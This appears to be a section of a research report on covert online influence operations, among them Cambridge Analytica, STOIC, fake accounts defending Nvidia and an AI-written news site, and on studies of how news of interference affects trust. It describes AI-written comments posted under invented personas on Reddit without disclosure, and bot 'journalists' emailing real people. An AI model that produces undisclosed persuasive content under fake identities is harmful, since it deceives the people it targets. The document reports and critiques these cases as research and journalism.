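Cambridge Analytica, an offshoot of the British firm SCL, worked for Ted Cruz's and then Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaigns. Its work was a borderline influence operation, since the campaigns publicly reported paying it, but voters did not know where it got its data. According to Open Rights Group's *Bigger than Cambridge Analytica*, the company claimed that it had thousands of data points on each American voter and could use them to manipulate how people voted.

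Some of the data came from a Facebook app built by Aleksandr Kogan, an academic at Cambridge University. According to the law firm Seyfarth, 250,000 to 270,000 Americans used the app. The app also collected data on some 50 to 65 million of their friends, who had not agreed to it.

In March 2018, newspapers published a former employee's account of the data collection, and Channel 4 News broadcast undercover recordings of the chief executive, Alexander Nix, boasting about his methods. The company announced its closure on 2 May, saying the coverage had driven away virtually all its customers and suppliers. Its statement is unusually direct evidence that exposure can put a contractor out of business.

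The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), began investigating political uses of data in May 2017, ten months before the scandal. It examined 42 computers, 31 servers and more than 300,000 documents. In its final letter to Parliament, the ICO (2020) concluded that the company had built its models mostly with off-the-shelf tools, and that the company's staff had worried about their leaders' public claims of impact. The ICO found no involvement by the company in the Brexit referendum, apart from some early enquiries about data held by the UK Independence Party.

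These findings make it less likely that the company had unusual power over voters. But the ICO was investigating how the company handled data and did not test whether its advertisements changed votes.

Some readers took the letter as an acquittal. The International Institute of Communications' headline, *No evidence that Cambridge Analytica misused data* (2020), is too strong, because the ICO had found poor data practices that would probably have led to further action if the company had kept trading. The US Federal Trade Commission had also ruled that Cambridge Analytica deceived people when it harvested their data (Hunton, *FTC Issues Final Order in Cambridge Analytica Case*). Lucas (2020), in *Brexit Spin Masters Jump on Unconvincing Cambridge Analytica Conclusions*, stressed that unlawfully obtained Facebook data had been used to support Trump's election. He was right to object, but a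 company can obtain data illegally and still gain little from it.

The penalties bore little relation to who had done what, and nobody was punished for changing votes. SCL Elections, the parent firm's political arm, was fined £18,000 for ignoring an order from the ICO, and Nix was banned from running companies for seven years. Facebook paid £500,000 in Britain. In the United States, the FTC (2019) imposed a $5 billion penalty on Facebook for deceiving users about their control over their personal information, in breach of an earlier order. That was more than 200,000 times SCL's fine, although it covered conduct unrelated to Cambridge Analytica.

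The scandal also affected legislation. California's Consumer Privacy Act, passed in June 2018, names Cambridge Analytica in its list of reasons for the law. Campaigners were already working on a ballot measure with similar aims before the scandal, so the scandal probably made the law easier to pass but did not give them the idea.

The company's sales pitch helped ruin it, because a firm that has told customers it can manipulate millions of voters will struggle to argue, once caught, that its methods were ordinary. Trump's campaign, which had the most to gain from those methods, suffered no comparable damage.

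### STOIC

In May 2024, Meta and OpenAI named STOIC, a political marketing firm in Tel Aviv, as the operator of a network of fake accounts, many posing as Americans, that posted about the war in Gaza. Researchers had already described the network without identifying the firm. In *Pro-Israeli Influence Network* (2024), the Israeli watchdog FakeReporter counted 449 fake accounts on X that had posted 56,153 tweets, and 148 fake accounts on Facebook.

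Meta removed 510 Facebook accounts, 11 pages, a group and 32 Instagram accounts. About 500 accounts had followed the pages and about 2,000 had followed the Instagram accounts. Real users often replied that the operation's comments were propaganda. OpenAI rated none of the five operations it described that month above Category Two on the Breakout Scale. The New Arab reports that accounts linked to the operation's three fake news sites had tens of thousands of followers, but that figure includes Twitter.

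FakeReporter concluded that the network targeted legislators and tried to make American support for Israel seem widespread. As with the UAE's testimony for the UN, a small audience does not mean the campaign failed, because the accounts replied directly to politicians. But there is no public evidence that any legislator changed position.

A week after the companies' announcements, *Israel Secretly Targets U.S. Lawmakers With Influence Campaign on Gaza War*, a New York Times investigation, cited four Israeli officials and documents showing that the Diaspora Affairs Ministry had commissioned the campaign and allocated about $2 million to it. At that budget, even 50,000 genuine followers would have cost about $40 each.

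The minister, Amichai Chikli, denied the allegation and accused FakeReporter of slandering Israeli soldiers and the state. Michigan Public reported that STOIC did not respond to NPR's requests for an interview. The public source code of the fake news sites contained the firm's domain name and referred to a user whose name resembled that of a STOIC co-founder. This is fairly strong technical evidence that STOIC did the work, but the evidence that the ministry paid for it comes from the officials and documents that the newspaper cited.

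Those who exposed the campaign did not think it had worked. The Week's *Israel targets US in secret influence campaign* quotes FakeReporter's Achiya Schatz, who called Israel's role "reckless and probably ineffective". Meta banned STOIC and demanded that it stop, but the US government does not appear to have imposed sanctions on the firm or the ministry. The campaign was still active on X when The New York Times published its investigation.

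### The accounts that defended Nvidia

The client is much harder to identify in a more recent case. On 10 November 2026, Model Republic's *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang and attacked lawmakers* described more than 400 apparently fake accounts on X, Bluesky and Reddit. Since November 2025, they had posted thousands of times in support of Nvidia, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and against limits on selling those chips to China. Dozens of the accounts defended Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, when the Financial Times reported that US intelligence believed he had had an affair with a Chinese spy.

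The evidence of coordination is good. Six accounts made the same argument about chip exports in nearly the same words, and one account posted an identical reply three times in eight minutes. X listed about 80% of the accounts as based in the United States but warned that nearly all of those locations might be inaccurate. The network also supported the Rapid Support Forces, one side in Sudan's civil war. Hundreds of ordinary Americans are unlikely to support both Nvidia and a Sudanese militia, so a contractor with several clients is a much better explanation.

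Model Republic traced the network to an Israeli influence operation that claims to have gone out of business. A Washington Post investigation, summarised in *Jensen's affair with a woman suspected of spying for China* (Mark, 2026), found that the Israeli newspaper Haaretz had earlier linked some of the accounts to a firm called Koios. Haaretz had reported that Koios used about 20 fake profiles and several websites to defend Serbia's president, Aleksandar Vučić, according to BGNES's *Netanyahu's associates polish the image of Aleksandar Vucic's regime for a fee*. Koios described itself as a fraud prevention firm.

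The Nvidia campaign used some of the same accounts as the earlier network, but this does not prove that Koios was still running them in 2026. Former employees could have taken them over, or someone could have bought them.

Nothing published so far shows who paid. Nvidia said it had recently learned of the accounts and had tried and failed to identify their source. The company stood to benefit from looser export rules, but so did its shareholders, resellers and Chinese customers. The contractor's location is also weak evidence of who the client was, and Mark is right that the link to Koios does not establish that Israel organised the campaign.

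No one has published a count of how many people saw the posts. The clearest effect was on the people the posts attacked. Dozens of accounts together replied more than 100 times in a year to Chris McGuire, a former US security official who advocates export controls. That is about two hostile replies a week, which is unpleasant but not enough to obscure his own posts.

Huang resigned two days after Model Republic published its findings, but he did so because of the affair. He had also received genuine public support. *There's a Burgeoning 'Stand With Jensen' Movement* (Pearl, 2026) reports that Elon Musk and other well-known executives signed an open letter demanding his return. *Activist Vanity Fair Writer, Unhappy Over Nvidia CEO's Return* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that he was back in the job by 27 November. These other events make it impossible to say whether the fake accounts harmed Nvidia.

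Suspicion can fall on a company even when nobody has identified the client. In one case, people noticed that posts attacking a Republican bill on chip exports shared the same wording and errors. The Daily Caller News Foundation reported that the bill's sponsor, Brian Mast, accused Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, of using "paid minions". Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* later found that more than 80 influencers had probably received money to promote articles favourable to the AI industry. Some of the campaigns were linked to two political groups, but the investigation did not establish that Nvidia had paid for any of them.

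### The Wire by Acutus

The Wire by Acutus, an AI-written news site that almost nobody read, caused more trouble for the people linked to it. It published 94 articles from late December 2025 until Model Republic exposed it in spring 2026. Posts on X had linked to its articles only four times, according to Tom's Hardware's *News site linked to OpenAI super PAC sent bots posing as journalists*, and Patrick Hynes, president of the public relations firm Novus, did about half of that sharing.

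The site was exposed after a reporter named Michael Chen emailed loaded questions to Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation. Calvin could find no trace of Chen at the publication and forwarded the email to Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project, the AI industry watchdog behind Model Republic. A detection tool classified the email as machine-written. It also classified 69% of the site's articles as fully machine-written and another 28% as partly machine-written.

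Johnston then found that anyone with a browser could see the site's code and data. These included a button for generating story drafts and a system for collecting quotations from real people by email. An automated reviewer had marked 42 of the 94 articles as needing revision, but the site had published all of them anyway.

The link to the AI industry was indirect at first. Novus listed Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm, as a client. Targeted Victory's chief executive had co-founded Leading the Future, a $125 million political committee backed by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. A shared client would not prove that the committee had anything to do with the site. The site also ran articles favourable to drug companies, cryptocurrency and several Senate candidates.

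The committee's response was stronger evidence. It said that an outside vendor appeared to have used the platform without its knowledge, and that it had stopped working with that vendor. Obsolete, a newsletter critical of the AI industry, doubted the committee's claim that it had not known. But nobody has published evidence that the committee ordered or approved the fake journalism, and the committee has confirmed only that a vendor used the site.

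OpenAI has repeatedly distanced itself from the committee. It said in June that Brockman had supported the group in a personal capacity and that the company neither directed the group's activities nor had visibility into them. A Washington policy strategist quoted in Obsolete says congressional offices treat the committee's wishes as OpenAI's. If so, a vendor's obscure website added to OpenAI's reputational problems, though the company may have had no part in the site.

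The vendor lost a client because of the exposure, but the committee's sister organisation, Build American AI, soon faced more allegations. In May, the journalist Taylor Lorenz reported that marketing agencies working for Build American AI had offered influencers $5,000 per TikTok video to warn about Chinese AI. She and Johnston later connected the organisation to two X accounts that posed as opposing sides of the AI debate. One of the accounts posted violent imagery. It isn't clear when that work was commissioned, so these reports don't show that the group continued after being caught.

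### Undisclosed AI comments on Reddit

An operation with no client and nothing to sell provoked one of the angriest reactions. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with about 3.8 million members where users state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The researchers did not tell users that AI had written the replies. They used some of the accounts to pose as a male rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter.

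The forum has its own measure of persuasion, which made it attractive for an experiment. Users who change their minds award a "delta" to the comment responsible. The researchers tested three kinds of comment:

- **Generic:** the model saw only the user's post.
- **Personalised:** the model also received guesses about the user's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had made from their posting history.
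- **Community-aligned:** a model trained on comments that had previously earned deltas wrote the reply.

The accounts posted about 1,700 comments. In a draft summary, the researchers reported that personalised comments earned deltas 18% of the time, generic comments 17% and community-aligned comments 9%, compared with about 3% for ordinary users. Using personal data therefore barely raised the success rate, although it was one of the most disturbing parts of the study.

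The comparison with ordinary users probably makes the AI look more effective than it was. Human commenters on Reddit often write one hurried sentence or comment after the discussion has ended, and the researchers did not assign posts to humans and AI at random. Invented personal experience may also explain some of the effect, and the forum's users had asked for counterarguments.

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told the forum on 26 April. The moderators objected to the lack of consent and the false identities, and pointed out that the forum prohibited undisclosed AI comments. Reddit banned the accounts. Its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and said the company was preparing formal legal demands.

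The university formally warned the lead researcher and promised stricter ethical review. Its ethics committee had advised the team beforehand to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but this advice was not binding. The researchers agreed not to publish their results.

The users' main grievance can't have been that they were persuaded, because they had come to the forum for that. They would have had nothing to complain about if a real trauma counsellor had changed their minds. The university even used the experiment's apparent success as a defence, arguing in its initial reply to the moderators that the study had produced important insights at minimal risk. The objections about consent and fake identities would have been just as strong if the comments had persuaded nobody, although the claim that AI was up to six times as persuasive as people surely attracted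 some of the press coverage.

Nobody publicly exposed the accounts during about four months of posting, even though the forum's members enjoy finding flaws in arguments. The researchers faced consequences because they admitted the deception and worked for a university with a reputation to protect, whereas a contractor would have had no reason to admit it.

### Does exposure deter clients, or do firms return under new names?

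Exposed firms and their staff often return to the business. In June 2018, a month after Cambridge Analytica announced its closure, the Associated Press reported that several of its former employees were at a new company, Data Propria, which was working on Trump's 2020 campaign. Psy-Group, an Israeli firm that had offered to use fake online personas to support Trump in 2016, also collapsed. Two of its people then started a new deception business, which changed its name again in 2021, according to an article on Election Law Blog.

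Some contractors have hardly any public identity to lose. In May 2026, Reuters reported that French authorities suspected a company called BlackCore of smearing left-wing candidates in local elections. Reuters could find no reference to BlackCore in Israeli corporate records, and the company's website and LinkedIn page went offline after journalists sent questions. France's disinformation watchdog, Viginum, named the firm in June and said its methods had apparently also been used in Angola, Togo, Scotland and New York. TRT World reported that Viginum could not say who had commissioned the French campaign. Viginum had earlier described the campaign's reach as "limited", according to *Attack on our democracy*.

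Some of the best evidence about how clients respond to exposure comes from Angola. In 2022, Meta removed a network run by another contractor, Mind Force. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Mind Farce* describes one group of accounts in the network that praised Angola's ruling party and criticised the opposition. A Mind Force employee's LinkedIn profile named the Angolan government as his client. Citizen Lab's *BlackCore's Influence Operations for Hire* (2026) later found that BlackCore had trained Angolan government employees and supervised them as they launched their own operation. The LinkedIn profile doesn't prove that the government hired Mind Force, but if it was accurate, the earlier exposure did not deter the government, which found a new supplier and began learning to run operations itself.

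The Israeli government has also continued to pay for influence abroad since the STOIC affair, although some of the later work is less secret. The Forward reported that the firm Bridges Partners registered as a foreign agent in the United States and disclosed that it had received nearly $200,000 to recruit and coordinate influencers for Israel. The Hanover Institute's disclaimer also names an Israeli government agency. Exposure may have led the government to prefer openly registered contractors, but it could have chosen them for other reasons. Someone who sees an influencer's video may still not know who paid for it.

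Private clients probably risk more from exposure, because customers and investors can leave them. Cambridge Analytica's clients abandoned it within weeks, and Leading the Future dropped its vendor. In both cases, clients cut ties with an exposed contractor, but that does not show they gave up covert influence. When Facebook banned Rally Forge in 2020, it took no action against the firm's client, Turning Point USA.

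The known cases may make deterrence look weaker than it is, because journalists can report on firms that come back under new names but not on companies that decided against hiring such firms. A better test would compare the clients of exposed contractors over several years with similar clients whose contractors were never exposed. That would require knowing who the clients were, and in the Nvidia and BlackCore cases nobody outside the operations has been able to identify them.

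## How does news of an operation affect public trust?

Exposing an influence operation also affects people who never saw its posts but read about it in the news. In experiments, news of foreign interference can make people trust an election less, but the largest losses of trust appeared in experiments that described imaginary elections in which the interference helped the winner. Studies that used news of real interference found narrower effects. Most of the experiments measured reactions only minutes after people read or watched something.

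"Trust" covers several attitudes in this research. A person can doubt the result of one election, be dissatisfied with how democracy is working, or stop believing news stories, and still prefer democracy to any other system. Researchers have found changes in some of these attitudes but not others.

### When a foreign government helps one side

Tomz and Weeks (2019), in *What Americans really think about foreign interference in U.S. elections*, reported by far the largest effects. In March and April 2018, they had 2,948 American adults read about an imaginary presidential election in 2024. In one version, a foreign country (China, Turkey or Pakistan) stayed out of the election. In the others, it endorsed a candidate, sometimes with a threat of consequences if that candidate lost, or acted directly by giving money, spreading true or false information, or hacking voting machines. The researchers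 randomly varied whether the country favoured the Democrat or the Republican, and the favoured candidate always won.

Only 5% of respondents disapproved of a country that stayed out of the election. Disapproval was 35 percentage points higher when the country endorsed a candidate, 75 points higher when it spread damaging but true information, and 81 points higher when it spread lies. Respondents therefore objected mainly to a foreign government taking part at all, and whether it told the truth made little difference.

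The effect on trust depended heavily on which party benefited. When the country used endorsements or threats to help the Republican, Democrats' trust in the election and faith in American democracy fell by 22 to 45 points, but both barely changed when it helped the Democrat in the same way. Republicans similarly lost more trust when it helped the Democrat. Direct action reduced trust further, again with a gap between the parties. The fuller account, *Public Opinion and Foreign Electoral Intervention* (Tomz and Weeks, 2020), adds that people were more supportive of retaliation when the foreign power had sided with their opponents, although they rejected a military response even then.

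These figures probably exaggerate the effect of an ordinary exposure. The scenario presented the interference as a fact, whereas real exposures usually leave some doubt about who was responsible and how many people saw the material. Endorsements and threats are also public acts, so the 22-to-45-point range does not describe reactions to a covert operation. Most importantly, the favoured candidate always won in the scenario. The favoured candidate also won in the United States in 2016 and in the first round of Romania's election in 2024, but most exposed operations involve no such victory that exposure could cast doubt on.

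Ross, Vaccari and Chadwick (2022), in *Russian meddling in U.S. elections*, had 916 American social media users read news reports about a real operation by the Internet Research Agency. Some reports stated confidently that the agency had influenced Americans' behaviour, while others presented its influence as uncertain. The wording had no significant effect on how much readers thought the agency had influenced the public in general, but it did affect how much they thought it had influenced Republicans and Democrats. Those beliefs were linked to readers' confidence in the 2016 and 2020 elections and their satisfaction with democracy.

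The evidence is weakest for the last step. Ross and colleagues assigned the wording at random but could not do the same with beliefs about other voters. People who already distrust elections may be quicker to believe that the other party's supporters fell for Russian posts, which would produce the same link even if the news did not cause the distrust.

*Does Russian election interference damage support for US alliances?* tested how people in Japan reacted to information about Russia's interference in 2016. According to Defense One's *Foreign Meddling in US Elections Affects Allies’ Trust, Study Finds*, the study had more than 2,000 respondents. They became less confident that the United States would defend Japan, or would be able to, only if the text added that experts no longer considered American democracy to be functioning well. That expert judgment might have reduced confidence without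 any mention of Russia.

A study of a related threat, cyberattacks, found that news of an attack reduced trust in an election even when the target was a utility. Georgia Tech's *Cyberattacks Shake Voters’ Trust in Elections, Regardless of Party* describes a survey of more than 3,000 American voters before and after the 2024 presidential election. The researchers showed them invented but realistic news reports about attacks on election systems, attacks on other infrastructure such as the power grid, or a neutral subject. Supporters of the losing candidate lost the most trust, and two-thirds of Democratic voters became more sceptical of the result. Belief in the accuracy of the count fell by nearly twice as much among people who had voted on digital machines as among people who had voted by post.

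That last result suggests that people respond partly to whether a threat could have affected their own vote. Propaganda, by contrast, can change an election only by changing what voters want, so people have to believe it persuaded somebody to lose trust in the result because of it.

### Why people think that others are easily fooled

Few people believe that propaganda has worked on them. In 1983 the sociologist W. Phillips Davison named the "third-person effect", the tendency to think that the media influence other people more than oneself. In an American experiment from 2022, participants rated the influence of election misinformation on others at 4.1 out of 5 and its influence on themselves at 3.5. Unless the participants were harder to mislead than most Americans, they must have overestimated its influence on others, underestimated its influence on themselves, or both.

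People know the reasons for their own opinions but often see only the conclusions that strangers have reached. When a conclusion seems absurd, it is easy to assume that those strangers were manipulated, and news of an influence operation suggests who manipulated them. Someone who learns that Russians posted in support of a candidate may assume that many voters, particularly the candidate's supporters, saw the posts and believed them. They may then conclude that the election result did not reflect what voters really wanted.

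All of this can happen even if the operation persuaded no one. In 2016 the assumption about reach was mostly wrong, since the median Twitter user in the study by Eady and colleagues received no Russian posts at all. But people reading a news story about the operation can't easily know that. The findings of Ross and colleagues fit this account fairly well, because the wording of the news changed what readers thought of each party's voters but not their view of the public as a whole.

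Following the news does not seem to protect people from believing that misinformation influences others more than themselves. In a survey of 2,474 Americans, Nisbet, Mortenson and Li (2021) found that those who paid more attention to political news saw a larger gap between the influence on others and on themselves. The pattern was strongest among Democrats and independents. People who thought others were being misled were also less satisfied with American democracy, though a single survey can't establish which belief came first.

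Northwestern University's *New Research Shows Perceptions of Online Misinformation May Undermine Satisfaction with Democracy* describes two studies by Chloe Mortenson, Erik Nisbet and Kelly Garrett, published in 2026. In the first, about 670 Americans answered eight surveys between September 2020 and January 2021. The researchers compared each person's answers across the surveys, which removes the influence of stable traits such as education or a generally suspicious temperament.

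When people came to think that misinformation was more widespread, or that it influenced others more, their satisfaction with democracy tended to fall. For each one-point rise in perceived influence on others, satisfaction fell by an average of 0.13 points. Among liberals it fell by 0.25 points, while among conservatives the researchers found no significant link. Even here, the cause is unclear. Growing dissatisfaction could lead people to think misinformation is more widespread, and Donald Trump's refusal to accept his defeat that winter may have made people both more worried about misinformation and less satisfied with democracy.

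### Alarmist and balanced articles

Researchers have to assign warnings at random to find out whether the warnings cause dissatisfaction. *Negative Downstream Effects of Alarmist Disinformation Discourse* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2024) reports an experiment that did this with 1,790 Americans in May 2022. A third of them read an article that stressed the dangers of online disinformation. Another third read an article that cited the same research in almost the same words but added studies showing that false information has limited reach and effects. The rest read nothing. Neither article was about a particular influence operation.

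The alarmist article raised the perceived threat of disinformation by 0.17 points on a seven-point scale. The rating had little room to rise, because people who had read nothing already rated the threat at 5.6. The balanced article lowered the perceived threat by 0.81 points, almost five times as much as the alarmist one raised it.

Readers of the alarmist article were also 0.19 points less satisfied with the state of American democracy and 0.19 points more supportive of restricting online speech. The balanced article changed neither attitude. Both effects only just passed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and neither would have passed a stricter test that corrected for the researchers examining six political attitudes. The evidence for the reduction in perceived threat is much stronger.

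The alarmist article had no detectable effect on support for open debate, support for democracy as a system, or how important people thought it was to accept an election result even if the winners had relied on false information. The estimate for accepting election results rules out a fall of more than about a third of a point. Reading one such article may leave people a little gloomier about politics, but the study found no evidence that it turns them against elections.

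Jungherr and Rauchfleisch found that the balanced article did not raise satisfaction, and their margin of error excludes a rise larger than 0.19 points. This doesn't fit the idea that fear of disinformation is what makes people dissatisfied. If satisfaction moved in proportion to perceived threat, at the rate implied by the alarmist article's effect, the balanced article should have raised it by about 0.9 points. They suggest that people may react more strongly to alarm than to reassurance. Alternatively, the link between perceived threat and satisfaction may be much weaker than the alarmist article's effect suggests, or the alarmist article may have lowered satisfaction in some other way, such as by reminding people of political conflict.

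The "balanced" label is also slightly inaccurate. In a preliminary test, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch asked 150 people how big a problem each article made misinformation out to be, from 1 (no problem at all) to 7 (an extremely big problem). Readers gave the alarmist article 6.7 and the balanced one 2.2. Most of them evidently took the second article to mean that misinformation was a minor problem, so the experiment compared an alarmist article with one that was closer to reassuring than balanced.

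Reassurance did worse in the second Northwestern University study, an experiment with 2,177 Americans shortly before the 2022 midterm elections. Participants saw an infographic that described online election misinformation as widespread or rare, and as persuasive or unpersuasive, while a control group saw no infographic. The researchers expected the most reassuring version, which called misinformation rare and unpersuasive, to raise satisfaction with democracy.

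| Infographic's description of misinformation | Satisfaction compared with control (points) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Widespread and persuasive | −0.26 | Yes |
| Widespread but unpersuasive | −0.26 | Yes |
| Rare but persuasive | −0.15 | No |
| Rare and unpersuasive | −0.38 | Yes |

The reassuring version scored lowest, although it did not differ significantly from the other three. The researchers offer several explanations. People who can no longer blame misinformation for the country's troubles may conclude that something deeper is wrong. Participants may not have believed the message, since they rated the reassuring infographic as less credible than the others. Or years of bad news may have taught people to respond gloomily to any mention of the subject.

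The lower satisfaction in the infographic groups could also result from how the researchers screened participants. Everyone took a general attention check, but only people who had seen an infographic also had to pass a test of whether they understood it. Removing those who failed could have left the four infographic groups with more attentive participants than the control group. If attentive people were already less satisfied with democracy, all four groups would score lower than the control group whatever the infographics contained. The researchers adjusted for basic characteristics such as age and education, which reduces this problem but may not remove it. Both experiments found that an alarming message can lower satisfaction slightly, but their results differ on whether a calmer one is harmless.

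### Learning what AI can do

News about AI propaganda often includes a demonstration of how convincing AI-made text and pictures have become. In *Echoes of Doubt*, Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (2025) tested whether such a demonstration helps people recognise fakes. In November 2023, they showed some of their 897 Canadian participants a two-minute video in which ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney produced a false story that Vladimir Putin had been convicted of war crimes. Others watched the same tools produce a poem and a picture of a car made of potatoes. A control group watched no video. Everyone then judged whether the events in eight news items, half genuine and half made with AI, had really happened.

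People who had watched the Putin video were more likely than the control group to judge an item false, by roughly four percentage points (an odds ratio of 1.16). They were no better at telling true from false, because they were also more suspicious of genuine news. The potato video had a smaller effect that could easily have been due to chance.

This result is less certain than it first appears. Tulin and colleagues found the difference by analysing more than 7,000 judgements, eight from each participant. A person who is suspicious of one item tends to be suspicious of the next, so the judgements contain less independent evidence than their number suggests. When the researchers compared the groups using one suspicion score per person, the difference was not statistically significant. The evidence that the video failed to improve people's judgement is at least as good as the evidence that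 it made them more suspicious.

A similar demonstration in a newspaper had a more surprising result. In *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026) worked with the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a respected German daily. In February and March 2025, 17,199 people, nearly all of them subscribers, took one of two picture quizzes. One quiz asked which of two pictures AI had made, and the other asked in which countries the pictures had been taken. People got only 28% of the AI questions right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among the four possible answers.

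The AI quiz raised concern about misinformation by about 0.3 standard deviations. It also slightly lowered trust in every news outlet and platform the researchers asked about, including the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, whose rating fell by 0.02 points from 2.9 on a scale from 0 to 3.

Yet over the next three days, people who had taken the AI quiz visited the newspaper's pages about 2.5% more often than people who had taken the other quiz. Five months later, they were 1.2 percentage points more likely to still be subscribers, which meant roughly a third fewer cancellations. Campante and colleagues reason that when all sources become less reliable, readers have more need of a source that can check information, even if they trust it slightly less than before.

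The researchers estimate that the gain in subscribers is worth €456,000 a year to the newspaper. But among the roughly 6,000 readers whose subscriptions they could follow, the gain was fewer than 40 people. These readers also already paid for a newspaper they trusted almost completely. Someone who distrusts the press would have no such outlet to turn to, and might respond to the same quiz by giving up on the news altogether.

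### How large are these effects, and do they last?

Only two of the experiments told people about interference that had really happened, and neither found a simple loss of trust.

| Study | What participants read, saw or did | Real operation? | Effect on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomz and Weeks | Story of an imaginary election | No | Down 22 to 45 points among Democrats when endorsements or threats helped a Republican |
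| Ross and colleagues | News about the Internet Research Agency | Yes | Indirect, through beliefs about each party's voters |
| *Does Russian election interference damage support for US alliances?* | Information about Russian interference in 2016 | Yes | Lower only with an added claim that American democracy was working badly |
| Georgia Tech | Invented reports of cyberattacks | No | Lower, especially among the losing side |
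| Jungherr and Rauchfleisch | Alarmist article about disinformation | No | Satisfaction with democracy down 0.11 standard deviations |
| Northwestern University | Infographics about misinformation | No | Satisfaction down 0.08 to 0.21 standard deviations |
| Tulin and colleagues | Video about AI disinformation | No | About four points more news items judged false |
| Campante and colleagues | Quiz on AI pictures | No | Trust in news down 0.05 standard deviations |

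Apart from the imaginary election, the effects that can be put on a common scale are small, though larger than the effect of eight weeks of covert argument from a chatbot. The single open conversation in the chatbot study is a fairer comparison because researchers measured its effect within minutes, as they did with these messages. That conversation had a larger effect than any of the messages.

Some evidence suggests that the effects fade. In February 2026, about a year after the quizzes, Campante and colleagues surveyed 1,683 people and found that those who had taken the AI quiz were no more concerned about misinformation than those who had taken the other one. Gains in trust can fade even faster. Before the 2024 presidential election, researchers at UC San Diego showed people videos about election security. The videos increased trust, even when unverified claims of fraud followed them,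 but the increase had disappeared a week later.

One experiment can't measure the effect of years of news coverage. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch expect the effects of repeated warnings to add up, and think the high level of worry among people who had read nothing may come from warnings they had already heard. This is plausible, but their worry could also come from their own experience online, or from politicians accusing each other of lying. If the effect of a warning disappears within weeks, repetition might only keep worry at its existing level. An experiment that sent people several such stories over some months would help settle this, but none of the studies above did so.

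An experiment also tests the article in isolation. After a real exposure, politicians argue over the story and people discuss it with friends who share their views. A partisan who hears every day that foreigners stole an election might lose far more trust than someone who reads one calm report. Much of that loss would come from the politicians, who might have made the same claim without the exposure.

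### Is some of the lost trust deserved?

Some loss of trust is justified and shouldn't be counted as damage. If a foreign government really has hacked voting machines, news of it should lower people's trust in the count. Voters who learned in December 2024 that hidden payments had supported a candidate's campaign on TikTok also had good reason to think less of what they had seen there. A drop in satisfaction with democracy can be reasonable too, since people who read about an influence operation may be less satisfied because the authorities failed to stop it.

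Increased support for restricting online speech is even harder to classify as harmful. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch treat it as a harmful effect of alarmist coverage. They asked respondents whether governments and technology companies should act against false information or misbehaving users even if this somewhat limited free expression. People who care about both goals can reasonably disagree. The increase is worrying mainly if it happens because people misjudge how much disinformation there is.

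People should lose about as much trust as the facts justify, and in some of these studies they clearly did not. Tomz and Weeks described the same foreign conduct to everyone, but people's trust depended on whether it had helped their own party. An accurate judgement of the election would not depend on the reader's party. Either supporters of the winner reacted too little or supporters of the loser reacted too much, depending on whether the conduct really made the election less trustworthy. The experiment can't show which.

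The German readers' reaction was more reasonable than the Canadians'. The Germans had good reason to rely less on their own eyes, because they had just discovered that they could barely distinguish AI pictures from photographs. They lost very little trust in their newspaper and consulted it more often. The Canadians who became suspicious of genuine news had learned nothing that would help them pick out the false items. Half of the items in that experiment were fake, so a suspicious person did no worse than a trusting one. In an ordinary news feed, where most reports are true, the same suspicion would lead to more mistakes. It would also make it easier for politicians to dismiss true stories as fake.

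How much trust people should lose because of an influence operation depends largely on how many people it reached and how much it persuaded them. If hardly anyone saw its posts, voters have almost no reason to doubt the election, though they may have good reason to think worse of the government that ran the operation. They have more reason to doubt the election if a large operation favoured the winner and the result was close. Readers can't tell these cases apart unless the news report includes these facts.

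### How to report an operation

The balanced article that Jungherr and Rauchfleisch used is a reasonable model for reports on influence operations. It set alarming research beside evidence of limited reach and effects, and a report can do the same with figures from the case itself. It should give the number of views next to the number of posts, and compare the views with everything else that people saw. A reader who learns that the deceptive networks of 2020 had 37 million viewers, but doesn't learn the 0.3% figure, will get the wrong impression. Readers of the news about the Chinese campaign against Sanae Takaichi would have had less reason to think it had deceived many voters if reporters had given its tiny view counts as much space as its hundreds of staff.

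Reporters also need to be careful about how certain they sound. Ross and colleagues found that the degree of certainty about an operation's influence changed what people thought of Republican and Democratic voters, so "Russia swung the election" and "nobody knows whether the posts changed any votes" may leave readers with different views of those voters. The Japanese study suggests that reporters should leave out general verdicts on the health of democracy unless they have evidence for them beyond the operation itself.

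Naming the sponsor of disinformation can be useful, particularly when the name appears next to the material. *Source alerts can reduce the harms of foreign disinformation* (2021) describes an experiment that showed 1,483 people Facebook and Twitter memes based on real disinformation and tested labels attributing them to a "foreign government" or to a particular one, such as Russia's. As the title indicates, such labels can reduce the harm. Because each label concerns a specific post, it also gives readers less reason to doubt everything else than the Canadian video did.

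Officials can help by explaining the limits of what happened. Gomez and Shandler, who study public reactions to cyberattacks, advise leaders to release more information after an attack, because people feel less dread once they understand how limited it was. They acknowledge that officials may dislike this, since investigators are often unsure of the facts and naming a culprit has political consequences. Investigators face the same difficulty when they first report on an influence operation. They may know who ran the accounts long before they know how many people saw the posts. In that case, the report should state that the size of the audience is unknown and avoid implying that it was small.

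Reassuring claims about influence operations also need evidence. People found the infographic that described misinformation as rare and unpersuasive the least credible. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch limit their argument to Western democracies, and exclude countries at war, such as Ukraine, and those under sustained foreign pressure through many channels, such as Taiwan. Even in a Western democracy, a standard paragraph about how little propaganda achieves would have been misleading in a report on the Georgescu campaign, which plainly had a large audience. An accurate account of a small operation may leave public trust no higher than before, as the balanced article did, but it would give readers a better idea of how much to worry.

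## Do operators want to be exposed, and does exposure stop them?

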